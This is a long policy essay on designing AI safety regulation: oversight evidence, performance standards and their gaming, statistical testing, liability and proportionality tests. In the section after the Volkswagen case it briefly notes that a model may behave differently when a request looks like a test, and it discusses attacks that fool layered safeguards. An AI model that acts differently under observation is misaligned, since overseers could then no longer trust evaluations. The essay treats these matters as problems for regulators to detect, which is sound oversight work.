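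In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with ChatGPT recommendations they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate such output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The physicians evidently resisted some of the bad advice, but the training did not make them reliable overseers.

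*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on human oversight in hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

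The broader evidence is less discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. A duty of human oversight therefore makes the most sense where the overseer has better judgment than the system. Such overseers are becoming harder to find as models improve.

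Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they are still often misled. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

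Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. He proposes that agencies show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. One way to do this is to plant known errors among routine cases and count how many the reviewers catch. The company has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone. Reviewers who expect planted errors may be more alert than usual, which is welcome as long as the planting continues after the inspection.

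### The case for a duty that companies can fake

A named technique is at least easy to check. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that specific rules can encourage box-ticking. But if Local Law 144 had only told employers to use hiring software fairly, the students would have had nothing to look for. Gerchick's team could criticise the audits because the law had forced some employers to publish them. One employer also told Wright's team that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

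Companies can also comply in form only with rules that require a safety plan or set a general principle. A developer can publish a plan that commits it to very little, or write a memo declaring its safeguards "proportionate" without testing them. A regulator may take longer to show that the memo's claim is unsupported than to notice a missing audit. The risk of compliance in form only is therefore a poor reason to abandon named techniques unless the alternative comes with a regulator that can judge substance.

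However, a named technique is more likely to give false reassurance, because its name suggests a result. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said companies now had to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias, although the law has no pass mark. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring the published summary to state what the exercise did not test and that completing it does not mean the system was found safe.

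### Signs and repairs

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every record. If 5% of a company's records are faulty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one faulty record with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate of the fault rate, but it can show whether a closer inspection is worthwhile.

Developers can also hire two red teams to work separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100, and the teams would have found 32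 of them. The method usually underestimates the total, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

| Sign of compliance in form only | Repair |
|---|---|
| Red-team exercises never affect a release or a safeguard | The developer states beforehand which findings would delay release, then reports what it did about each finding |
| A report gives an attack success rate but not the number of attempts or the testers' access | The report must include both, and the regulator gives no weight to claims that nobody outside the company may check |
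| An indicator improves, but nobody measures the conduct behind it | The regulator measures the conduct in unseen scenarios, and the developer may not train on the indicator |
| Most companies say that the duty does not apply to them | Companies file their reasons for exemption, and inspectors check a sample |
| Nearly all published results are favourable | Auditors send every result to the regulator, including those the company does not publish |
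| Results leave out people or cases with missing data | The auditor also calculates the result under the worst plausible assumption about the missing data |
| Human reviewers approve almost everything | The company plants known errors and reports the share that reviewers catch |
| The report lists only the flaws that testers found | Two separate teams estimate how many they missed, and the developer later reports flaws that outsiders discovered |
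| Inspectors rarely find a violation | A second body re-examines a sample of the same companies |

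## Requiring a measured result

Several remedies for compliance in form only measure what a safeguard achieves, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. A required-result duty makes this kind of measurement the legal requirement.

### What the drafter has to choose

*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) summarises David Hemenway's (1980) account, in which a performance standard has three essential parts. The requirement states the rule's purpose in words, the criterion puts a number on it, and the test shows whether a company has met that number. For the model that finds software flaws, the requirement might be that the model gives attackers no material help, and the criterion could be fewer than one success in a hundred intrusion tasks. The test would consist of the tasks, the tools the model may use, the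 number of attempts and the rules for counting a success.

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead distinguish required levels based on acceptable risk from those based on what known technology can achieve. If a regulator picks a limit of one in a hundred because the best current filters achieve it, the limit should tighten as filters improve, and a model that meets it may still be dangerous. If the regulator picks it because a higher rate would endanger hospitals, the limit should stay where it is, even if no developer can yet meet it and the duty amounts to a ban. A statute should therefore state the basis for its number. When only one method can reach the level, the White House budget office considers it "misleading and inappropriate" to call the rule a performance standard, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* notes.

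The developer knows its model best but also gains the most if the model passes. As a compromise, the developer could run the full test and the regulator could repeat part of it with tasks the developer has not seen. How often to test depends on how quickly the product changes. A test before release only predicts how a model will behave after months of updates and new attacks, whereas a continuous monitor on a smokestack measures the plant's current emissions.

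Test conditions can also multiply over the years. Cary Coglianese, quoted by Montgomery and colleagues, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took decades to refine its tests for engine emissions. Manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand the tests, and they can still face enforcement action over an engine their experts think has passed.

### Where performance standards fail

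Coglianese argues that the case for performance standards is still largely theoretical. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), he describes four problems:

- Conflict: a flexible rule does not reconcile opposing interests. Businesses and environmental groups have often sued the EPA over its emissions limits.
- Fraud and gaming: a company can use its freedom of method to evade the rule, especially if the regulator has trouble measuring performance.
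- Teaching to the test: a company can meet the limit in the way that suits it best, even if that does little for the rule's purpose.
- Tunnel vision: a company can reach the one required result by sacrificing something else that matters.

A rule that tests for only one result can defeat its own aim, as American rules on medicine bottles show. Regulators first required only that the bottles be hard for children to open. Adults struggled to open them too, and many left them open afterwards, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test that adults could open the bottles. Similarly, the first air bag test used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

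A limit on successful intrusions would encourage the same mistake. A developer could meet it by making a model refuse every question about security, and the hospital's own team would lose a tool for repairing its systems. The regulator can reduce this risk by also measuring how often the model helps with legitimate work. Coglianese accepts that any form of regulation can suffer from the four problems. He argues that a narrow, highly specific goal makes some of them more likely, so regulators need to watch how companies use their freedom.

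### Volkswagen passed the test

Volkswagen's diesel scandal was a case of a company gaming a required result, though people often cite it as a case of gaming detailed rules. American law limited tailpipe pollution and let manufacturers decide how to stay below the limit. Some of Volkswagen's engines couldn't meet the limit without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The company installed software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the emissions controls only during the test.

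Coglianese writes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, that Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution on the road as the limit implied. The company evaded the standard for seven years. Regulators discovered this only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that one judgment against Volkswagen was $14.7 billion.

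The EPA had brought a similar case in 1998, when it sued manufacturers of truck engines that met the emissions limit in the laboratory. After a period on the road, the engines' computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to improve responsiveness, which increased emissions. The manufacturers disputed this but settled for $83 million.

American law already limited emissions and banned "defeat devices", which cheat emissions tests, but regulators did not routinely measure emissions outside the laboratory. An AI regulator could measure a model in normal use by sending test requests through ordinary customer accounts, mixed in with other traffic. This matters more for AI than for cars, because a model may behave differently when a request looks like a test, even if no engineer programmed it to.

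Penalties also have to reflect the chance of discovery. The Mercatus Center advises agencies to consider large penalties where fraud is likely or costly. If a company saves $100 million by cheating and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion for cheating to cost more than it saves on average.

### New Zealand measured too late

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. Roofs and walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but builders could choose the design and materials. Many chose smooth cladding with no drained gap behind it, narrow eaves or none, and, later in the decade, untreated timber frames. Water that got in could not dry out, and the frames rotted out of sight. Council inspectors and private certifiers had approved the houses when they were new and walls that would leak looked much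 like sound ones.

Coglianese puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. In a 2009 report for the government, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected, most likely 42,000, and put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion. The code contributed to the problem, but so did the fashion for houses without eaves and the switch to untreated timber.

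Keeping water out was the right result to require, but the first reliable measurement came years after the builder had been paid. By then, others had built thousands of houses the same way. Inspectors could have tested sample walls with water before approving a new type of cladding. Where no early test exists, a specific rule may be safer. Since 2005, New Zealand's official guidance has called for a drained cavity behind the cladding of riskier designs.

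### How much evidence a pass requires

The number of trials needed to verify a result depends on how rare the failure is. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials for that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

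The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Read the other way, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n. Each failure that does occur raises the number of trials:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the rate | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million |
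|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 525 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 875 million |

For the hacking model, a failure is an intrusion task that the model completes despite its safeguards. A regulator enforcing the limit of one in a hundred therefore needs at least 300 distinct tasks. Twenty tasks built on variations of one software flaw provide much less evidence than twenty built on separate flaws.

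A short test can also fail a good model. A model that completes one task in 200 is twice as safe as the law requires, but it would complete at least one of 300 tasks, and so fail, 78% of the time. With 1,050 tasks and up to five successes allowed, the same model would fail 43% of the time. Longer tests cost more but are fairer to developers.

Retakes create the opposite problem by making it easier to pass by luck. A model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-task test. If a developer can submit ten slightly different versions at that level and release whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 40%. The law should therefore make developers report every attempt and count the results together unless the developer has materially changed the safeguards.

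### Driverless cars: injuries before deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads then saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse.

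These are minimum figures for cars that never fail. A company would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing, with the same confidence, that its cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. For injuries, it would need about 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe enough before release by test-driving alone.

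Ten years later, one company has the necessary mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The published rates are 0.67 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 180 crashes against an expected 1,020. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes against an expected 58.

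Waymo analysed its own record, but outsiders can check much of it because the company must report these crashes to a federal regulator and publishes the data for download. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed version of the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. It matches the human figures to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. The least certain step adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities involved get little snow, so a regulator could not use it to approve driving in a Minnesota winter.

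Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The human rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a statement from the American road safety agency. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's entire mileage.

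A law that required 250 million death-free miles would also reject many safe cars. A fleet with 82% fewer deaths than human drivers would still have a 42% chance of at least one death over that distance. One death would raise the requirement to 395 million miles.

The benchmark also changes over time. The estimated human rate for 2025 was 1.10, which raises the distance required without a death to 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise it to 303 million. A duty to be "as safe as a human driver" must therefore specify the drivers, roads and year. It also needs a confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that car manufacturers sometimes use 50% for components, which would cut the 250 million miles to 58 million.

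Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. They are a reasonable way to judge the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the newest version. If every update restarted the count, no company could finish it. Regulators can combine the record of past versions with tests of each new one, and limit how many cars receive an update at first. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot studies and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

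A regulator of self-driving cars can use injuries as an early measure of the risk of deaths because the same mistakes, such as failing to see a pedestrian, cause both. The measure would miss a danger that causes few minor accidents before a serious one, such as an attacker taking over the whole fleet at once.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

To verify that an AI system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need 30,000 system-years without one. Twenty systems would take 1,500 years to accumulate that record, and developers replace their models every few months. Waiting for the evidence would also mean risking the disaster that the law is supposed to prevent.

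Nuclear regulators face the same problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident with core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and nobody can observe a single plant long enough to confirm that it meets this benchmark. Engineers instead estimate the plant's accident rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, whose failures are common enough to count.

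In principle, an AI developer could do the same with its safeguards. Suppose an attack has to get past refusal training, a filter and a human reviewer, which miss 1 in 20, 1 in 20 and 1 in 25 attacks. Testers could check these rates with 60, 60 and 75 trials without a miss. If the safeguards fail independently, all three will miss 1 attack in 10,000. But if 1 attack in 100 uses a disguise that fools all three, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the calculated rate. Testers therefore also have to attack the safeguards together.

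Most severe AI risks have no established list of components with known failure rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus and calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. A law that requires a measurable result before any disaster has to use a less direct measure.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model counts as too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Experts derive one by starting with the harm and working backwards. An attacker who wants to shut down a hospital has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move through the network and avoid detection. If writing the code is the step that stops most attackers, the threshold could be the ability to write such code unaided. Testers then choose tasks that represent this ability and set the score at which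 a model counts as having it.

The result is available before release, and the tests are repeatable. But each step involves a judgement, and the score does not measure how many people would use the model for an attack or how much damage they would do. The threshold becomes a required result only if the law also states what must be true of a model that exceeds it. For example, the law could require that, with safeguards on, the model scores no better than a public search engine would allow.

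A risk threshold limits the probability of the harm itself. It might require that the chance of a model contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. One way to set this limit is to divide the acceptable number of expected deaths a year by the number of people the attack would kill. Accepting one expected death a year gives the 1 in 10,000 limit here. Another way is to copy a level of risk that society already accepts for a comparable technology.

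The law also has to specify whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If twenty models each just meet an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 500 a year.

A risk threshold reflects what the public cares about more closely than a capability threshold does, but it is much harder to verify. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk. The EU code lets developers choose their risk tiers but requires a safety margin.

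**Expert estimates from test scores.** A test score must be linked to a probability, at present mostly through expert judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, then fell to about 0.4% if there were also safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

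These estimates are useful because they connect a test that anyone with access can run to a harm that must be prevented before it is observed. But experts can be very wrong about AI. Most expected models to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030, but a model had already reached it when the institute published the study. Their probabilities may still be right, since forecasting progress and judging its consequences are different tasks, but the mistake is a reason to allow for error in them.

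Informed people can also disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Those forecasts predate today's models and concern AI in general, but under a legal limit of 1%, only the experts would have found a violation.

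Small disagreements grow when experts multiply the probabilities of several steps. If an attack needs five steps and one expert gives each a 10% chance, the total is 1 in 100,000. An expert who gives each step 20% gets about 1 in 3,000, which is 32 times as high. A regulator that lets developers choose their own experts may therefore be letting them determine the result.

A law can still make good use of such estimates by requiring developers to publish the steps, the range of answers and how they selected the experts, and to base decisions on the higher estimates. It should not treat the final figure as a direct measurement. For release decisions, a capability threshold is easier to enforce, provided the regulator revisits the reasoning behind it.

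### Liability after the harm

A legislature can avoid choosing a test by making developers liable for the harm their models cause. Liability is the most direct way to require a result, because it is based on the actual damage rather than a proxy score. Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory test and reduce the car's emissions while it lasted. A developer would gain nothing from a model that behaved well only during tests if it had to compensate a hospital that the model later harmed.

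The economist Steven Shavell set out the main considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the available safeguards, as AI developers do. It also covers dangers that the legislature did not foresee. But it gives weaker incentives when a company could escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm.

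The second problem is severe for catastrophes. If a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would prevent five times that much expected harm but save the developer only a quarter of what it spent.

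Companies may also no longer exist by the time anyone discovers the harm. In New Zealand, many developers of leaking homes had closed their companies before the owners could sue. Local councils, which had approved the houses and could not close down, paid a large share of the damages, and many owners paid for repairs themselves.

Compulsory insurance helps somewhat, since an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to inspect the safeguards and charge careless companies more. But insurers also limit their cover, and they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, $950 million of the expected yearly harm is beyond what the company could pay. If a smaller accident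 with the same cause happens one year in ten, adding $9.5 billion to the damages for each would restore the missing incentive.

The proposal works only if small accidents come first and courts can recognise which ones were near misses. If such near misses happened only once in a hundred years, the extra damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the company has. For a danger that isn't preceded by small accidents, the legislature still has to require safeguards before release.

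## Writing and applying a proportionality test

Under liability rules, a court weighs the cost of a safeguard against the danger only after someone has suffered harm. A proportionality duty requires the company to weigh them before release and gives a regulator an assessment to check. But two engineers could agree on how likely a model is to help an attacker shut down a hospital network and on what a filter would cost, and still disagree about whether the law requires the filter.

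### What the clause has to settle

A drafter can prevent many of these disagreements by answering seven questions:

- Whose risk counts? It could be the risk to the company, to its customers, or to anyone an attacker could reach with the model's help.
- What is the baseline? A safeguard looks more valuable next to a model with no protection than next to one that already has a good filter.
- Which costs count? Engineers' time is easy to include. Postponed sales are harder, and so is the loss to a security team that the filter wrongly refuses.
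- How heavily does safety weigh? The law might or might not require a safeguard that costs £2 for every £1 of harm it prevents.
- What should the company assume when it doesn't know? It could use its best guess or a pessimistic one.
- May a small company do less?
- Does the law bar some risks whatever it would cost to avoid them?

### The British test

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The coal board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. The Court of Appeal replied that only the dangerous ones needed it. Lord Justice Asquith said that the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. An employer may leave a measure out only if it proves a "gross disproportion"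 between the two, with the burden of the measure far outweighing the risk. A measure whose burden only somewhat outweighs the risk is therefore still compulsory.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has answered much of the rest in guidance to its inspectors. The risk includes danger to the public as well as to workers. The baseline is normally the present situation, but for something still being built it is an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. Under this rule, an AI developer could not count ordinary safeguards on a new model as extra costs. The company's size and finances are irrelevant, because HSE wants companies to compete on equal terms.

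The courts have never defined "gross" numerically. HSE has no formula either, but its nuclear specialists started from rough factors that HSE gave a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. For risks to workers, a measure could cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion was gross. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a factor above 10 is unlikely.

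Under the checklist's rules on costs, a company may count only what it spends itself, without "gold plating", and must subtract any savings. If a safeguard merely postpones production, the company may count the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the income itself. Suppose a safeguard delays an AI model's release by two months, in which it would have made £300 million of sales. If customers buy the model later, the delay costs about £3 million in interest at 6% a year. If they never buy it, the loss is closer to £300 million. HSE allows the smaller figure where a plant's life depends on how long it operates rather than on the calendar. A developer could reasonably answer that its model will be obsolete by a certain date however late it starts selling. A clause that refers only to "cost" would allow either figure.

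Inspectors rarely have to do these calculations. HSE thinks that it makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with relevant good practice, such as an approved code. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for its inspectors, describes the test as mainly qualitative. Inspectors ask what more the company could do and why it should not do it. For novel risks, good practice is only a starting point. That limits how much of the British approach carries over to frontier AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models.

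### The Hand formula and Article 32

American negligence law has a similar balance without the bias towards safety. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury (L). He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

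Economists compare a safeguard's cost with the harm it would prevent, rather than with P × L, the whole expected loss, because few safeguards remove all of it. Suppose the expected loss is £10 million a year and a safeguard that costs £8 million would prevent £3 million of it. Read literally, the formula requires the safeguard because £8 million is less than £10 million. On the economists' reading, the company may leave it out because £8 million is more than £3 million. Courts also apply the formula less mechanically than the algebra suggests. Judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

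Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists considerations instead of setting a formula. A company that handles personal data must take measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article's examples of such measures include encryption and regular testing. Following an approved code or certification scheme can help a company show compliance.

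The article is a good model for specifying whose risk counts, because the regulation names the people the data is about and not the company. But it is a poor model for weighing cost against risk, because it lists cost as a factor without indicating how much risk a given saving can justify. A company could argue that high costs permit a lower level of security. A regulator could answer that cost affects only the choice of measures, since the paragraph on assessing the right level mentions risks and not costs. The wording supports both readings, so a drafter who copies the article into an AI law should add a sentence specifying which one applies.

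### Proportionality in the EU safety code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code for models with systemic risk, uses proportionality mainly to limit paperwork. Under Recital (c), risk assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks, so the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail in documents and reports, should depend on the risk. A developer may write less about a less dangerous model and need not repeat an assessment that still holds.

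The test for releasing a model is stricter. Under Measure 4.1, the developer judges whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin included. The margin must cover abilities the model gains after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what it can do, and safeguards that attackers bypass or disable. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, strengthening the safeguards, and assessing the risk again. Neither measure has an exception for cost. A small company may put less detail in its report but must meet the same condition.

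A developer could try to use recital (c) to justify a release that Measure 4.2 forbids. That would be a weak argument, since another recital requires readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A more serious weakness in the code is that it lets the developer define "acceptable" and doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The developer must still justify its decision to the EU's AI Office, with details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

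| | British safety law | Hand formula | GDPR Article 32 | EU safety code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose risk | Workers and the public | People the defendant could foreseeably injure | People whose data the company handles | The public |
| Baseline | Present situation, or good practice for new designs | What the defendant actually did | Not stated | The model's full abilities, compared with the model behind its safeguards |
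| Costs | The company's own | The burden of precautions | Costs of implementation | None in the release decision |
| Weight on safety | Heavy | Equal to cost | Not stated | A limit with a safety margin |
| Uncertainty | Cautious assumptions | What a reasonable person would foresee | Not stated | Covered by the margin |
| Small companies | Same standard | Same standard | No exemption | Shorter reports, same limit |
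| Risks barred at any cost | Yes, as regulators' policy | No | None in the article | Yes |

### A balance with three safeguards

Suppose the model that finds software flaws creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would cost £10 billion, so the expected loss is £10 million a year. The developer could add three safeguards, and the law requires each one unless its cost exceeds its benefit by more than a set factor.

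| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Yearly benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: automatic filter | £2 million | £10 million | £5 million | £5 million | 0.4 |
| B: identity checks on users | £8 million | £5 million | £2 million | £3 million | 2.7 |
| C: human review of suspicious use | £15 million | £2 million | £1 million | £1 million | 15 |

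With a factor of 1, as in the Hand formula, the developer needs only the filter. With a factor of 3, it also needs the identity checks. Raising the factor to 10 adds no requirement, because human review costs 15 times its benefit.

The estimate of the risk makes a bigger difference. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, every benefit in the table is a tenth as large. The filter then costs four times its benefit, and a factor of 3 requires nothing. If the chance is 1 in 100, every benefit is ten times as large, human review costs only 1.5 times its benefit, and the same factor requires all three safeguards. Each safeguard becomes compulsory at a particular yearly chance of attack:

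| Factor | Filter | Identity checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 375 | 1 in 67 |
| 3 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,125 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 667 |

A tenfold change in the factor has the same effect as a tenfold change in the estimate. But the British factors for the public range only from 2 to 10, while two experts who disagree modestly about each step of an attack can produce estimates that differ 32-fold. A legislature that spends months debating the factor and leaves the estimate to the company is therefore probably neglecting the more important number.

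The result also depends on the order in which the company considers the safeguards and whether it groups them. At a factor of 3, human review fails the test if the company considers it last. But the three safeguards together cost £25 million and prevent £9 million of expected harm, a ratio of 2.8, so the package passes. HSE's guidance could support either approach. It calls for the combination of measures with the lowest remaining risk, provided the costs are not grossly disproportionate, but doesn't specify whether each addition has to pass.

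Bundling safeguards can also reduce safety. At a factor of 1, a company could bundle the cheap filter with human review and reject both, since they cost £17 million together and prevent £7.5 million of harm. Even when the company judges safeguards separately, the order can change the result. At a factor of 10, human review passes if the company considers it before the identity checks, and then the identity checks pass as well. The fairest rule is to start with the safeguard that prevents the most harm per pound and then judge each addition separately.

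### How a ceiling differs from a balance

A balancing test determines which safeguards a company must adopt, and lets it proceed with whatever risk remains after it has adopted them. A ceiling limits the remaining risk, regardless of how much it costs the company to comply.

Suppose the three safeguards work by making an attack less likely. The yearly chance starts at 1 in 1,000. It falls to 1 in 2,000 with the filter, 1 in 5,000 with the filter and identity checks, and 1 in 10,000 when human review is added to both. A ceiling of 1 in 3,000 would permit release with the filter and identity checks. If the law adds a threefold safety margin, the developer has to show a chance of 1 in 9,000 or lower, so it also needs human review, although this costs 15 times its benefit. With a tenfold margin, the developer could not release the model, because no combination of the safeguards achieves 1 in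 30,000.

The two rules can also differ in the other direction. A model that starts at a risk of 1 in 5,000 is below the ceiling without any safeguards, but a balance with a factor of 3 still requires the filter. For a model that starts at 1 in 100, the balance requires all three safeguards and then permits release at 1 in 1,000, which is three times the ceiling. A balance alone therefore allows the most risk where risk is hardest to reduce.

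British nuclear regulation combines a proportionality test with numerical limits on risk. ONR sets levels above which it considers a risk unacceptable, even if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. It then expects the operator of an existing facility to stop, unless there is no safer alternative. The limits are needed because, under HSE's guidance, an inspector cannot use the proportionality test to reject a design that a business needs to achieve its essential purpose. The inspector can only require the company to reduce the risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a developer whose business is releasing the most capable models could easily argue that its case qualifies.

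A ceiling can block a model whose benefits exceed its dangers, so it is best kept for harms that nobody could repair or compensate.

### The dispute over "gross"

The British government is reconsidering how heavily the proportionality test should favour safety, at least for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the test sometimes works as a "ratchet" that requires ever lower risks for negligible benefit. The government largely agreed in a March 2026 policy paper, which gave the example of a radiation target for the public of 0.02 millisieverts a year. That is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources.

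The Taskforce recommended that companies do what is "proportionate", without a test of gross disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, links this to a 2011 judgment of the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had proposed wording to the Taskforce that was nearly the same as its recommendation. The government's paper made a narrower promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

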